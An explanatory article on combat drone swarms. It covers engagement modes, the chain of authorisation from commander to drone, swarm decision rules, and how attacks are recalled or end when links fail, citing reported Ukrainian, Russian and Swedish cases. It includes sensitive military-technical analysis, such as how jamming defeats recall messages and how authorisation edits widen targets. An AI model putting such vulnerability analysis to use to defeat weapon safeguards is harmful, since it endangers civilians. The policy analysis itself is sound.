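# Human override of engagement modes in combat drone swarms, and the safeguards against its misuse

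## What is a combat drone swarm, and what does its engagement mode decide?

A combat drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that share information and coordinate their actions so that one person can direct many of them. Some or all carry weapons. Armed forces want swarms because pilots are scarce, and because a defender who can shoot down one drone may not cope with thirty arriving together. An armed swarm needs an engagement mode, a setting that fixes which attack actions its software may take without new human input. Some people call it the kill-mode setting. Commanders must be able to override it when an attack is going wrong, but the same power could let a disloyal insider, or a stranger with a stolen login, start an attack that no commander wanted.

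*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a paper on how to define such weapons for legal and policy debate, describes swarming as a technology that is not yet fully mature. It says that interest is mostly in aircraft that would succeed by saturating a defence rather than by precision. It also argues that definitions should single out swarming because it raises concerns of its own.

### One operator and many drones

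An attack by many drones is not necessarily a swarm attack. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched small attack drones from cargo trucks near several Russian air bases and struck bombers on the ground. President Zelensky said afterwards that the operation, Spider's Web, had used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators. Although the SBU said some drones continued along a planned route under software control after losing their signal, each drone reportedly had its own pilot, so Spider's Web was mainly a mass attack by separately piloted aircraft.

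An order to hit the wrong target at one of those air bases would have had to pass through many pilots, any of whom could have balked or asked a question, and an order to stop would have had to reach them all. In a swarm, both kinds of order can pass through one person at one console.

Several countries are working towards that arrangement. In January 2025 Sweden announced a project by its defence ministry and the manufacturer Saab that would let one soldier operate up to 100 drones, according to Brussels Signal's *Sweden to test drone swarm as country bolsters NATO defence* (2025). That soldier would make the key decisions in place of individual pilots, according to Militarnyi's *Sweden tests drone swarm technology*, which also reports Ukrainian trials in October 2024 where seven teams of manufacturers showed their systems, with software combining several dozen drones. Janes described a British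 demonstration in which operators in a shipping container, well behind the notional front, directed one or more swarms of mixed aircraft.

An American test used live warheads, though with far fewer than a hundred drones. On 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator commanded three drones that destroyed three separate targets, according to Auterion (2026), which supplied the software. Auterion's announcement says service members observed the test, but Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* says they conducted it.

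Writers disagree about how much independence the word "swarm" implies. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats swarms as decentralised by definition. That would exclude a group that coordinates through a ground station, and the British container looks much like such a group. For questions of override it is better to consider both designs, because a central station is a single obvious point from which people can stop an attack and which an intruder can target.

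### Where the human stands

Discussions of autonomous weapons usually place the human in, on or out of "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, choosing it and attacking it. Human Rights Watch set out the three positions in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input.

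These labels describe a stage of an attack better than they describe a machine. In an essay republished by Salon, Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame recounts a Ukrainian strike in November 2025 on what was probably a Russian tank. An operator picked the target, the radio link failed, and the drone guided itself through the last stage of flight. The human was therefore in the loop when the target was chosen but out of it by the time of impact. "On the loop" is the most fragile position because it requires a working link, enough time to react, and a person who can follow many drones at once.

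A human may control only some of the three steps in an attack: activation, authorisation and release. Activating a weapon means switching it on and sending it out. Authorising an engagement means permitting an attack, within limits of target, area, time or number of weapons. Release happens when a bomb leaves its mount or a warhead goes off. A soldier with a rifle does all three within seconds. A drone operator may activate the weapon and authorise the engagement before launch, then leave the release to software several minutes later and several kilometres away. When journalists report that a drone killed "without human involvement", someone has almost always activated the weapon, but it is usually unclear how narrow the authorisation was.

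Governments set different requirements for human control over targeting, and some are reconsidering theirs. McAuliffe reports that Ukrainian defence ministry rules require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them told the Financial Times that adversaries would not care about keeping a human in the loop.

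### What the setting decides

Air-defence forces have used a version of the engagement mode for decades. A missile battery may have only seconds to deal with an incoming aircraft, so commanders set the rules for firing in advance. In American and NATO doctrine, they do this through the weapons control status, which has three levels. The right-hand column below illustrates how each level might apply to a swarm and is not doctrine.

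| Status | What an air-defence crew may do | What a swarm's software might do under the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a formal order | Search, track and report, but attack only on a specific human order |
| Weapons tight | Fire only at targets it has positively identified as hostile | Attack objects that meet set criteria for a hostile target, inside a set area and time |
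| Weapons free | Fire at any target it has not positively identified as friendly | Attack anything in the area that it does not recognise as friendly |

Switching from weapons tight to weapons free allows a swarm to fire at objects that nobody can identify. Commanders can accept this in airspace they have closed to civilian traffic. Weapons free is much more dangerous on the ground, where a farmer, a medic and a surrendering soldier may all fail to match any "friendly" pattern.

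The analogy with air defence doesn't extend to the decision to fire. A crew on weapons free still includes a person who looks at the radar track and may decide not to fire, and the status only limits what that person is allowed to do. In a swarm, the setting may control the software directly, with nobody in between. An engagement mode therefore has to specify both what the weapons may attack and how much fresh human approval each attack needs, which air defence could keep separate. A swarm could have a very narrow target list and no human approval at all, or a broad list with a person confirming every strike.

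The adjustable setting appears in commercial software as well as in theory. Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes software for AI on board drones, describes one such system in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). The software has separable modules for reconnaissance, position estimates, target ranking, navigation and steering. Reconnaissance can run without triggering an approach to the target, so whether a drone scouts or attacks depends partly on how the software is configured. Scaleout presents this as a way to field the same system at different levels of autonomy depending on the mission, the aircraft and the rules of engagement.

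### Stopping is not the reverse of releasing

An override is a human command that changes what the system would otherwise do. It changes the permission state, which is the set of actions the software may execute at a given moment. Each action is a combination of weapon, kind of target, place and time. A stopping override removes actions from the set and adds none, while a releasing override adds at least one action, even if it also removes others.

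Some commands that look like restrictions are actually releases. Suppose a swarm may attack radar vehicles in one valley until two o'clock, and its commander moves the permission to a smaller valley next door. The permitted area shrinks, but anyone in the second valley is now exposed to a weapon that could not lawfully attack there a minute earlier. The command therefore needs the same checks as any other release, as does a command that cancels an earlier stop.

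Stop and release commands deserve different treatment because mistakes in them have different consequences. A mistaken stop wastes a mission and may leave friendly troops without support, which can be grave, but a mistaken release kills people who should have lived, and no later command can undo that. Factory machinery follows a similar principle. Any worker can hit the emergency stop, but resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. This is a reason to let many people stop a swarm quickly, but only a few release it, slowly and within tight limits.

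Those entitled to stop an attack should be able to do so with few approvals and little delay, but the system should still check who they are. If anybody could broadcast a stop command, an enemy could defeat an expensive swarm with a cheap transmitter. Using a single login for both stopping and permitting attacks would still work badly, because the login would be either too slow for an emergency stop or too weak to guard against unauthorized attacks.

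National positions on human control differ in the same way. Russian officials, in McAuliffe's account, stress the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon or to limit the types of target it may engage, and do not insist that a person verify each target before a strike. Their approach combines limits with an override that can stop the weapon, whereas Ukraine's rule requires a human decision before an attack. The Russian approach depends heavily on someone being able to communicate with the drone, and investigators' examinations of Russian drones suggest that this was often impossible.

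### What armies have fielded or tested

The most dramatic claim has the weakest evidence. Around mid-2024, near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine, a Ukrainian unit reportedly sent out ten small quadcopters in what their makers called "Terminator" mode. The story became public on 10 June 2026. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist reported his account, and most later versions trace back to it.

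According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian retelling, the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to fully autonomous control. The operators had no video and could not intervene. People chose the area and activated the drones, and software found and attacked whatever it recognised there. Kokhanovskyy's own description, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", sounds like a weapons-free mode confined to a set area.

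This account is hard to verify. No footage of the attack exists. The unit sent piloted drones to the area afterwards and concluded from what they saw that the test had killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck. Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку* notes that Kokhanovskyy was not there. Both Ukrainian articles place the test during counter-offensive fighting, which fits the summer of 2023 better than mid-2024, unless they mean a local action. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) prefaces its account with "if confirmed". McAuliffe points out that some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so they may not have selected targets independently.

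Kokhanovskyy said that the test led to no wider use because the defence ministry bars full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but that officials were discussing a looser rule. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, made a similar claim in July 2026. He said that Ukraine had struck targets in occupied Crimea with a drone that chose them without any radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone.

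The evidence on Russia's V2U attack drone, reportedly fielded in early 2025, comes from recovered examples that Ukrainian military intelligence took apart. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports secondhand the agency's findings that an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, ran the flight and target-selection software, and that the drone navigated by comparing its camera picture with stored photographs of the terrain. McAuliffe adds that examples from late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment that would suggest an operator.

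That is good evidence of what the V2U could do, but weaker evidence of what any one V2U did. People launched it and presumably chose where to send it, and the software could then choose the target. But the hardware is not enough to establish how narrow the human instructions were on a given flight, and the earlier examples, which did have communications equipment, may have flown under closer control than the later ones.

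The strike on Zaporizhzhia is much better documented. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times published the investigation on 24 August, and most other accounts repeat it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* is the fullest of these. Investigators found another Jetson Orin, holding unencrypted images of the terrain and code that listed the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs of the hardware.

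People chose the petrol station as the target, and software chose the aim point within it, most likely the propane tanks. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building and blew up short of its target. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and others called the strike "fully autonomous", which somewhat overstates the drone's autonomy because people chose the site. McAuliffe more accurately calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more critical, saying that the operators picked a category of target, not a victim. That is true, though a piloted drone can also hit a building by accident. But a pilot might have seen the people in the last seconds and turned away, and nobody had the means to do that here.

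*Πόλεμος στην Ουκρανία*, in the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone flew with about five others and that none of them emitted radio signals. They look more like several copies of the same weapon with similar instructions than a swarm, because without radio they would have needed another way to coordinate, and the published findings mention none. The Bakhmut quadcopters may not have been a swarm either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls them one, but the accounts describe ten drones searching one area and don't establish whether the drones shared any information.

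The Swedish case took place on a test range, with nobody in danger. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors presented its ALMA (Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition) project as a concept in January 2026, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *How the industrial giants will scale up*. A loitering munition is a weapon that circles over an area while it looks for a target. At the company's winter demonstration, a drone running Scaleout's software searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest among the objects it found, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took under 320 seconds. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, which draws on a report by Ars Technica and a video by Scaleout.

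Humans set the mission's parameters, pressed the start button and kept a pilot in reserve as a failsafe. They also drew the map that the drone relied on, a point Amir (2026) put in the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Scaleout's own summary, in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure*, also says that onboard logic selects targets from the mission's requirements. So humans gave broad authorisation, and the software chose among the vehicles and handled the release. The reserve pilot put a human on the loop, at least formally. How useful that was depends on the radio link, and the demonstration's selling point was that the mission could run without one.

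This flight is often confused with a second Swedish one. In February 2026 Scaleout described a strike demonstration at Karlskoga in which a drone pursued its target with no operator in the loop. Tom's Hardware treats it as a separate event, and the targets listed for Karlskoga support that: a missile launcher vehicle, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. According to the Karlskoga account, the software scores every object in view by a weighted formula and updates the ranking during the flight, so the drone can switch to a higher-priority target without human approval. An operator who authorises such an attack is approving a scoring rule and may not know which vehicle the drone will attack.

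The Karlskoga test used a single aircraft. Scaleout's design already lets drones share detections when they have a radio link and store them when they don't. The company says the logical next step is swarms that divide up a search area and hand targets to each other.

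## How is a swarm authorised to attack?

A swarm can divide up a search area and hand targets from drone to drone, but it still needs somebody's permission to attack. That permission starts as a decision by a government or a senior commander, then passes through a staff, an operator and several layers of software before a drone releases a weapon. Real systems merge or skip some of these steps, but in most designs people make the early decisions and software makes the later ones.

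### From commander to drone

Governments and senior commanders begin by writing rules of engagement, which set out whom their forces may attack and in what circumstances. They also decide how senior an officer must be to order an attack with a given weapon. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, argues that the required rank should vary with the theatre and the weapon. A joint task force or a division might control weapons that search for targets deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or even a battalion could release less contentious ones. Deveraux warns that units would seldom get to use the weapons if only the secretary of war or a theatre commander could approve an attack. However, his proposal would give many more people the power to start an attack, so an intruder would have more logins to steal.

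The commander's staff then narrows the general rules to one mission. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires such weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intend. Deveraux complains that the directive covers the development of these weapons far better than their use, and that the word "appropriate" appears in it nearly two dozen times. He proposes that staffs work through a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas and the longest time a weapon may operate without human contact. The permitted targets could change from one phase of an operation to the next.

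An operator approves either one particular target or a whole class of targets within those limits. Deveraux thinks approving a class can be enough, because a trained staff that plans a lawful attack has already exercised the human judgement that American policy demands, just as it does before firing other destructive munitions. Richard Moyes, who leads the disarmament group Article 36, is much less comfortable with decisions that people cannot trace. He holds that human decision-making stops being meaningful when people do not know how a machine reached its decision, where its information came from or how current it was. Burak Oktenli reports Moyes's view in *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the West Point military academy.

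Much of this disagreement is about how long before impact staff approve an attack and how broadly they define the target. Staff who approve an attack on a known radar site two minutes before impact have a fair idea of what the weapon will hit, but if they approve attacks on any tracked vehicle that appears in the next six hours, they are mostly trusting the software.

Once the operator approves the attack, the console writes the approval as a message and signs it. A digital signature is a code computed from the message and a secret key, and the drone can use it to reject an order that somebody has altered or signed with the wrong key. The signature is evidence of which key signed the order, but not of who was at the console or whether they had the authority to order an attack.

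The swarm's software then chooses which drone should attack which target, based on distance, remaining battery power and type of warhead. People usually make no decisions at this step, so the software should only be able to assign targets and weapons that people have already authorised.

A limit on how many weapons a swarm may use is hard to enforce when its drones can't communicate. Suppose a commander allows a swarm of twelve drones, with one weapon each, to use three weapons. If the drones lose contact with each other, each may have no record of the others firing, so the swarm could use all twelve. A safer design gives three named drones a single-use permission each before launch, but if the enemy shoots one of them down, its permission is lost too.

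In the last step, immediately before release, each drone checks the proposed attack against its own copy of the authorisation. If it cannot establish something the check requires, such as its position when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, it should not attack.

*Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) describes a research design with a similar separation of roles. A mission can start only when the software has both sufficient sensor evidence and a separate authorisation. The programs that steer the vehicles cannot create a mission. Each vehicle also carries a hardware board that can block motor commands that would cause unsafe movement, but the board has no information about whether a target is lawful.

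The design also does not specify whether a person approves each mission. The authorisation may represent "human or policy oversight", so a rule that somebody wrote months earlier could apparently authorise a mission without a new human decision.

### What a well-bounded authorisation contains

An authorisation that said only "attack enemy artillery" would give a drone very little to check. In 2023 a United Nations group of government experts concluded that states developing autonomous weapons should limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. Those limits correspond to four of the six fields in the table below. The other two are the issuer, which makes it possible to hold somebody responsible, and the conditions for stopping. The right-hand column gives an invented example.

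| Field | What it settles | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who answers for the attack, and whether that person may order it | The commander of a named brigade |
| Target or target class | What the drones may attack | Tracked howitzers |
| Area | Where the target must be | A rectangle of woodland, 3 km by 2 km |
| Start and expiry | When a drone may release its weapon | 14:00 to 14:30 |
| Number of weapons | How many the whole swarm may use | Three |
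| Conditions for stopping | What halts an attack that the other fields allow | A stop command, or a person on foot or civilian vehicle within 200 metres of the target |

A drone may attack only if every field allows it. Continuing the illustration, suppose that the brigade commander's signature is valid and that the drones propose these attacks in turn:

| Time | Proposed attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
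| 13:58 | A howitzer inside the area, with nobody nearby | Refuse, because the authorisation has not started |
| 14:05 | The same howitzer, still with nobody nearby | Permit, leaving two weapons |
| 14:09 | A supply truck inside the area | Refuse, because it is the wrong class |
| 14:12 | A howitzer 100 metres beyond the northern edge | Refuse, because it is outside the area |
| 14:15 | Another howitzer inside the area, with a person walking 80 metres away | Refuse while the person is there |
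| 14:20 | Three drones each propose a different howitzer inside the area, with nobody nearby | Permit two and refuse one, because only two weapons remain |

Small edits to these fields can change which targets the drones could attack. If somebody changed the class from "tracked howitzers" to "military vehicles", the drones could attack the truck. If somebody moved the northern edge by 150 metres, they could attack the howitzer beyond it. Either edit is a releasing override, even though the person making it may think they are just tidying up the mission file.

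The staff must also specify in the authorisation whether its deadline applies to weapon release or to impact, because a weapon released ten seconds before the deadline may land twenty seconds after it. In the illustration, the deadline applies to release.

None of these limits can correct a mistaken identification. If the software mistook a tracked excavator for a howitzer, and the excavator was inside the area at 14:10 with nobody in view, the attack would pass every check. The limits do restrict the harm to what three weapons can do within six square kilometres in half an hour.

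The target class therefore probably deserves the most debate. Deveraux suggests that policy could forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled military vehicles that look like civilian ones. He also considers limiting such attacks to a short list of easily recognised targets, such as air-defence systems and tracked vehicles, but thinks this would make the weapons much less useful.

He also quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who objects that software that can recognise a combatant will still struggle to judge whether that person is a legitimate target, because the answer depends on context. Sparrow accepts that the problem matters less in roles where surrender is rare. In the illustration, the rule about people nearby would happen to protect a crew standing beside its gun with raised hands, but not one that had hung out a white flag and stayed inside.

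### How several drones reach one decision

A swarm has to classify an object before it can apply the class field, and its members may disagree about the classification. In a Lieber Institute article, Oktenli describes three ways of organising a group and argues that the answer to who decided is different for each.

The strictest rule is unanimity, under which a small group attacks only when every drone has met its own threshold. Oktenli says that small Ukrainian drone teams worked much like this early in the war, and that responsibility was fairly easy to trace because the human confirmations were explicit and recorded. But unanimity does not require that humans do the confirming. If software does it, the log shows only that the drones' computers agreed, and investigators would have to look to whoever authorised the attack beforehand.

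In a large distributed operation, by contrast, planners accept that many drones will fail and count the attack as a success if enough reach their targets. Oktenli sees Ukraine moving towards this kind of operation. Responsibility spreads across the whole group, since the conduct of any one drone does not show whether the operation was lawful. Investigators therefore need a record of what the group did together.

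A swarm could also use a voting rule, which is not quite the same as counting arrivals. It might attack when, for example, six of ten drones identify a target. To see why designers might prefer this to requiring unanimity, suppose each drone recognises a real howitzer nine times in ten, mistakes an excavator for a howitzer one time in ten, and makes its errors independently of the others.

| Rule for ten drones | Chance of approving a real howitzer | Chance of approving an excavator |
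|---|---|---|
| All ten must agree | About 35% | One in ten billion |
| At least six must agree | About 99.8% | About one in 6,800 |

Assuming that the drones make mistakes independently is far too optimistic. Drones in a swarm often run the same software, so if one mistakes an excavator for a target when seeing it from the south in poor light, its neighbours probably will too. In the worst case, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of approving an attack on the excavator goes back to one in ten under either rule. A commander who hears that ten drones agreed should ask how different their views and their software were.

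In the remaining arrangement, one drone or control element leads and the rest follow. Oktenli says analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British research body, have often described Russian long-range strikes this way. In principle, responsibility is easy to locate because somebody set the leader's parameters. But anyone who deceives or takes over the leader can misdirect the followers too. Oktenli would ask whether the person who set those parameters understood what the followers would do once committed. Followers that check each order against their own copy of the authorisation would at least reject a target outside the agreed area, but they might still attack an excavator that the leader had wrongly labelled a howitzer.

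The drones also have to check whether their readings describe the same moment. In the design by Borghoff and colleagues, every reading carries a time and a lifespan, and the software combines two readings only if they expire close enough together. This excludes some stale evidence, but not all. Suppose a radar reading made at noon has a lifespan of 60 seconds, and a camera reading made 55 seconds later has a lifespan of 5 seconds. Both expire at 12:01, so they would count as a match, even though a vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would have moved about 760 metres between them. Designers could prevent this by also limiting the time between observations.

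Oktenli's main conclusion is that engineers and commanders fix the rule for combining readings when they design the swarm, long before an attack. If the design never required a human decision, a commander cannot find one afterwards. Oktenli therefore wants lawyers to examine the rule during the legal review of a new weapon, and to be able to point to the human judgement in each mode of operation.

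That is sound advice, but stopping at "design time" may be too early for software with adjustable settings. An operator who can switch a swarm from unanimity to a six-vote rule on the morning of a mission is making part of the design decision. The reviewers would need to examine every setting and who can change it.

Oktenli also wants a tamper-evident record of which sensors agreed, the software's level of confidence and whether its assessment fluctuated. He admits that this record cannot establish whether the sensor data were accurate. If an enemy distorted the swarm's picture of its surroundings slowly, over weeks, the log of a wrongful attack could still look orderly.

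### What makers and NATO disclose about approval

Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design I* (Lieber Institute, 2026) surveys three systems in a US Air Force programme for uncrewed combat jets. Anduril's Lattice software runs on the company's Fury aircraft and lets one operator direct a team of vehicles. It breaks the operator's intentions into tasks and proposes actions, but according to Mako it does not independently authorise or execute lethal force. He says that Shield AI's Hivemind also only proposes actions, and that the operator can intervene at any time. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick carries out the operator's commands.

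Mako describes all three as having a human on the loop, which is a confusing label for what he reports. If Lattice and Hivemind cannot authorise lethal force, a human is in the loop for that decision, even if nobody is steering the aircraft. If the operator does nothing, a system with a human in the loop holds its fire because it needs approval, while one with a human on the loop attacks because nobody has objected.

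The tests that Mako describes don't resolve this. In February 2026 a Fury switched between Hivemind and Lattice in flight and completed the same mission points under both. That is good evidence that the aircraft can change software without landing, but Mako mentions no weapon release, so it is little evidence of who approves a shot. The switch also raises the question of whether limits that an operator has set in one company's software still apply when the other company's takes over. Mako says the switch preserves traceability, meaning that investigators could reconstruct what happened, but this doesn't ensure that the same limits stay in force.

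Other claims are too vague to assess. Mako says that Lattice's display lets operators "verify AI recommendations quickly", but he does not say how long this takes or how many targets it covers. He also says that Hivemind has independent monitors that keep the software's behaviour within set bounds, but does not specify whether those bounds cover targets and weapons or only safe flight. He is describing the makers' designs second-hand, and he cautions against assuming consistent compliance with the law. He lists proprietary algorithms and limited transparency among the obstacles for legal reviewers.

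NATO is much more exact in STANAG 4586, its agreement on how control stations and uncrewed aircraft from different countries exchange messages. A draft of the third edition is public, but GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists a later version from April 2017, so some details may have changed.

The draft separates control of an aircraft from control of its payload, such as cameras or weapons. One station may fly the aircraft while another operates the payload, so the person who launches a missile need not be the pilot. To send a weapons command, a station needs an authorised connection to the aircraft and control of its payload.

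The weapons command can arm, disarm, jettison or launch a weapon. It has fields for the target's position and speed and the number of weapons to release each time. The message body has no field for the person who approved the attack, the class of target or a cap on the total number of weapons. Those details may be stored elsewhere, such as in the wrapper around each message or in the operator's software.

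NATO provides some means of limiting when and where an aircraft acts. A station can attach constraints to an activity, and the aircraft may carry out the activity only if it satisfies all of them. A station can also define zones with up to sixteen corners, a range of altitudes, and start and end times. The standard types include zones that an aircraft must avoid, stay inside or survey. No standard type covers zones where attacks are allowed or forbidden, though makers can add their own types.

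The aircraft reports each weapon as "clear" or "not clear" for release. The draft's definition of that report does not specify who or what gives the clearance, so it could be a person at a console or a program.

This is partly because NATO did not set out to prescribe how its members organise their operations or how skilled their operators must be. Under the draft, two air forces could send identical messages even if one required a person to confirm every launch and the other let software issue the command. A maker's claim to comply with STANAG 4586 is therefore useful evidence of compatibility but almost no evidence of human approval.

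The reported Bakhmut test is the clearest contrast with the American designs. If the account in Small Wars Journal is right, any human approval came before the ten drones cut their communications link and began to search. Nobody has published the drones' authorisation, which may have consisted only of a map and a launch order.

The public record on the American systems still does not show how many targets one approval can cover, who may widen a target class in flight, or whether each aircraft rechecks its authorisation at the moment of release. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew exactly which conditions stop an attack could park civilian cars beside its guns. It is harder to see what an enemy would gain from learning whether a person approves each target or a whole class.

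## How is an authorisation withdrawn, and what happens when the link fails?

Once each drone carries its own copy of an authorisation, a commander who wants to withdraw it has to cancel every copy. This may be urgent, for example if a patrol reports families sheltering in the woodland or a ceasefire begins. The law of war requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An authorisation can end because somebody sends a recall (a message revoking it), because it expires at a time the staff set in advance, or because the drone loses a condition the attack requires, such as a reliable position fix.

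| How permission ends | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | A working link to every drone | Jamming, terrain or a broken radio blocks the message |
| Expiry | A trustworthy clock on every drone | The clock is behind, or the danger arises before the deadline |
| Loss of a required condition | Sensors and software that detect the loss | The sensors miss the change, or no sensor could detect it |

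Only a recall can convey a new human decision, such as a ceasefire, which a drone's camera cannot detect. But jamming can block a recall, and a drone that misses one keeps its permission to attack. A drone that loses its position fix, by contrast, should stop attacking. None of the three methods of withdrawal can bring back a bomb that has already been released.

The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines who may withdraw control of an uncrewed vehicle. A "command entity" is a human who can authorise someone or something else to control the vehicle, and can rescind that authorisation. A "control entity" may be a human or software, and can also authorise another controller and rescind that authorisation at any time. The right to rescind is useful only if the message arrives. Designers also have to ensure that if a commander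 withdraws control from one program after it has authorised a second, the second loses control as well.

### Recalling a hundred drones

Suppose a commander recalls 100 drones, and each independently has a 98% chance of receiving the message. The chance that all of them receive it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. On average, two drones miss the recall and may still attack.

Repeating the message seems to solve the problem. If a drone has a 2% chance of missing each of three broadcasts, and the failures are independent, its chance of missing all three is eight in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). The chance that every drone receives at least one is then about 99.9%.

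Jamming removes most of that gain, because jamming that blocks the first broadcast will probably still block the third. Suppose three-quarters of the failures come from jamming that lasts through all three broadcasts. Each drone still has a 98% chance of receiving any single message, but it also has a 1.5% chance of being jammed throughout. Three broadcasts then raise the chance that all 100 drones receive the recall from 13% to only about 22%.

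Drones that fly close together tend to lose the link together. In an extreme case, one jammer might block the link to the whole swarm in 2% of attacks, while the link works perfectly in the rest. All 100 drones would then receive the recall 98% of the time, compared with 13% if each drone independently had a 2% chance of missing it. The average number of misses would be two in both cases, but in the attacks where the link was jammed, all 100 drones might carry on. A manufacturer that quoted only the average would hide this risk, which matters most.

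Repeating a recall helps most when something changes between attempts. The operator might switch to another frequency or a satellite link, or the drones might fly out of the jammed area. Drones can also pass the recall to their neighbours, which works if the enemy has blocked the long link to the operator but not the short links within the swarm.

The operator also needs to know which drones received the recall. If each drone that receives it replies, and each reply has a 98% chance of arriving, about four drones will be silent after one broadcast. On average, two of them missed the recall, and the other two received it but their replies were lost. The operator can't tell which are which, and should assume that all four may still attack.

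Relays can also deliver messages in the wrong order. A drone might store an approval at 14:03, receive a recall directly at 14:06, and then get the old approval again from a neighbour at 14:07. If every order carries a sequence number, the drone can ignore any order older than the latest it has received. The routine signal that keeps the link alive could also carry the latest order's number, so a drone that missed the recall would find out from the next signal it receives.

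### How long should permission last?

An expiry time works without a link, so it limits the harm from a missed recall. In the earlier howitzer example, permission ran from 14:00 to 14:30. If the commander learned at 14:05 that families were in the woodland, any drone that did not receive the recall could attack for another 25 minutes.

The staff could instead grant permission for two minutes at a time and have the operator renew it every minute. A drone that lost the link would then stop attacking within two minutes, but an enemy could interrupt the attack by jamming the link for slightly longer than that. Whatever duration the staff choose, a shorter one would protect civilians better but make the attack easier to interrupt by jamming.

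Each renewal extends the time in which the drones may attack, so it is a releasing override and needs care. If the console sends renewals automatically, they are not evidence that anybody is watching. A reasonable compromise would be for the commander to approve a latest end time of 14:30 and for an operator to confirm every minute or two that the attack should continue. The operator could let the permission lapse early but could not extend it past 14:30.

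Burak Oktenli recommends a similar default in a June 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait for a limited period and abort if it did not receive the required authority. He argues that a machine that finishes an action before its supervisor can intervene has in practice acted without authority.

All of this assumes that the drone has the right time. Ordinary drift matters little over half an hour, since a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million would drift by less than a twentieth of a second. A wrongly set clock is much worse. If it were ten minutes slow, the drone would go on attacking until 14:40. Drones that take the time from satellite navigation also rely on signals that an enemy may jam or imitate. As a cross-check, they could count the seconds since launch and treat permission as expired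 when either the clock or the count reaches the deadline, or if the computer restarts and loses count.

### What a drone does when it loses the link

A drone's lost-link behaviour is what it is programmed to do when it can no longer receive its operator's signals. This matters in routine operations as well as emergencies, because drones flying without a constant live link have become fairly common in Ukraine, according to Small Wars Journal. The main options differ in what the attacker stands to lose and whom they endanger.

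| Lost-link behaviour | Military cost | Civilian risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a set place | Ends the attack, and may lead the enemy to the launch site | An armed drone flies over whoever lives along the route |
| Loiter and wait | Uses up battery and exposes the drone to fire | Low while the drone may not attack, but it must eventually come down somewhere |
| Self-disable | Sacrifices the drone, and may let the enemy recover it | Falling wreckage, or a live warhead if the mechanism fails |
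| Continue an approved attack | Lowest | Usually highest, because nobody can call the attack off |

Returning to base can be risky because it requires navigation, which the enemy may be jamming along with the radio. A safety briefing from NDIA, an American defence-industry association, lists unsafe returns to base among its concerns about uncrewed systems, along with loss of communications, inadvertent firing, and vehicles in an indeterminate state. A drone should make its warhead safe before it turns for home, and a swarm needs staggered routes so that dozens of aircraft don't converge on one landing site.

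The risk of continuing depends on how narrow and how recent the human approval was. Finishing an approach to a chosen target, as in the tank strike that McAuliffe recounts, is much less dangerous than searching for a new one. A person can walk most of a kilometre in ten minutes, so even when the target is a fixed building, an area that was empty when the operator last saw it may be occupied when the weapon arrives.

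Lost-link behaviour also determines how much a missed recall matters. If drones return, loiter or disable themselves after a minute without contact, those that miss a recall because of jamming will soon stop attacking anyway. If they are set to continue, the jamming that blocks the recall also leaves the commander with no other way to stop them. Depending on this setting, the two drones that miss the message in the earlier illustration could stop after a brief delay or carry out two unwanted attacks.

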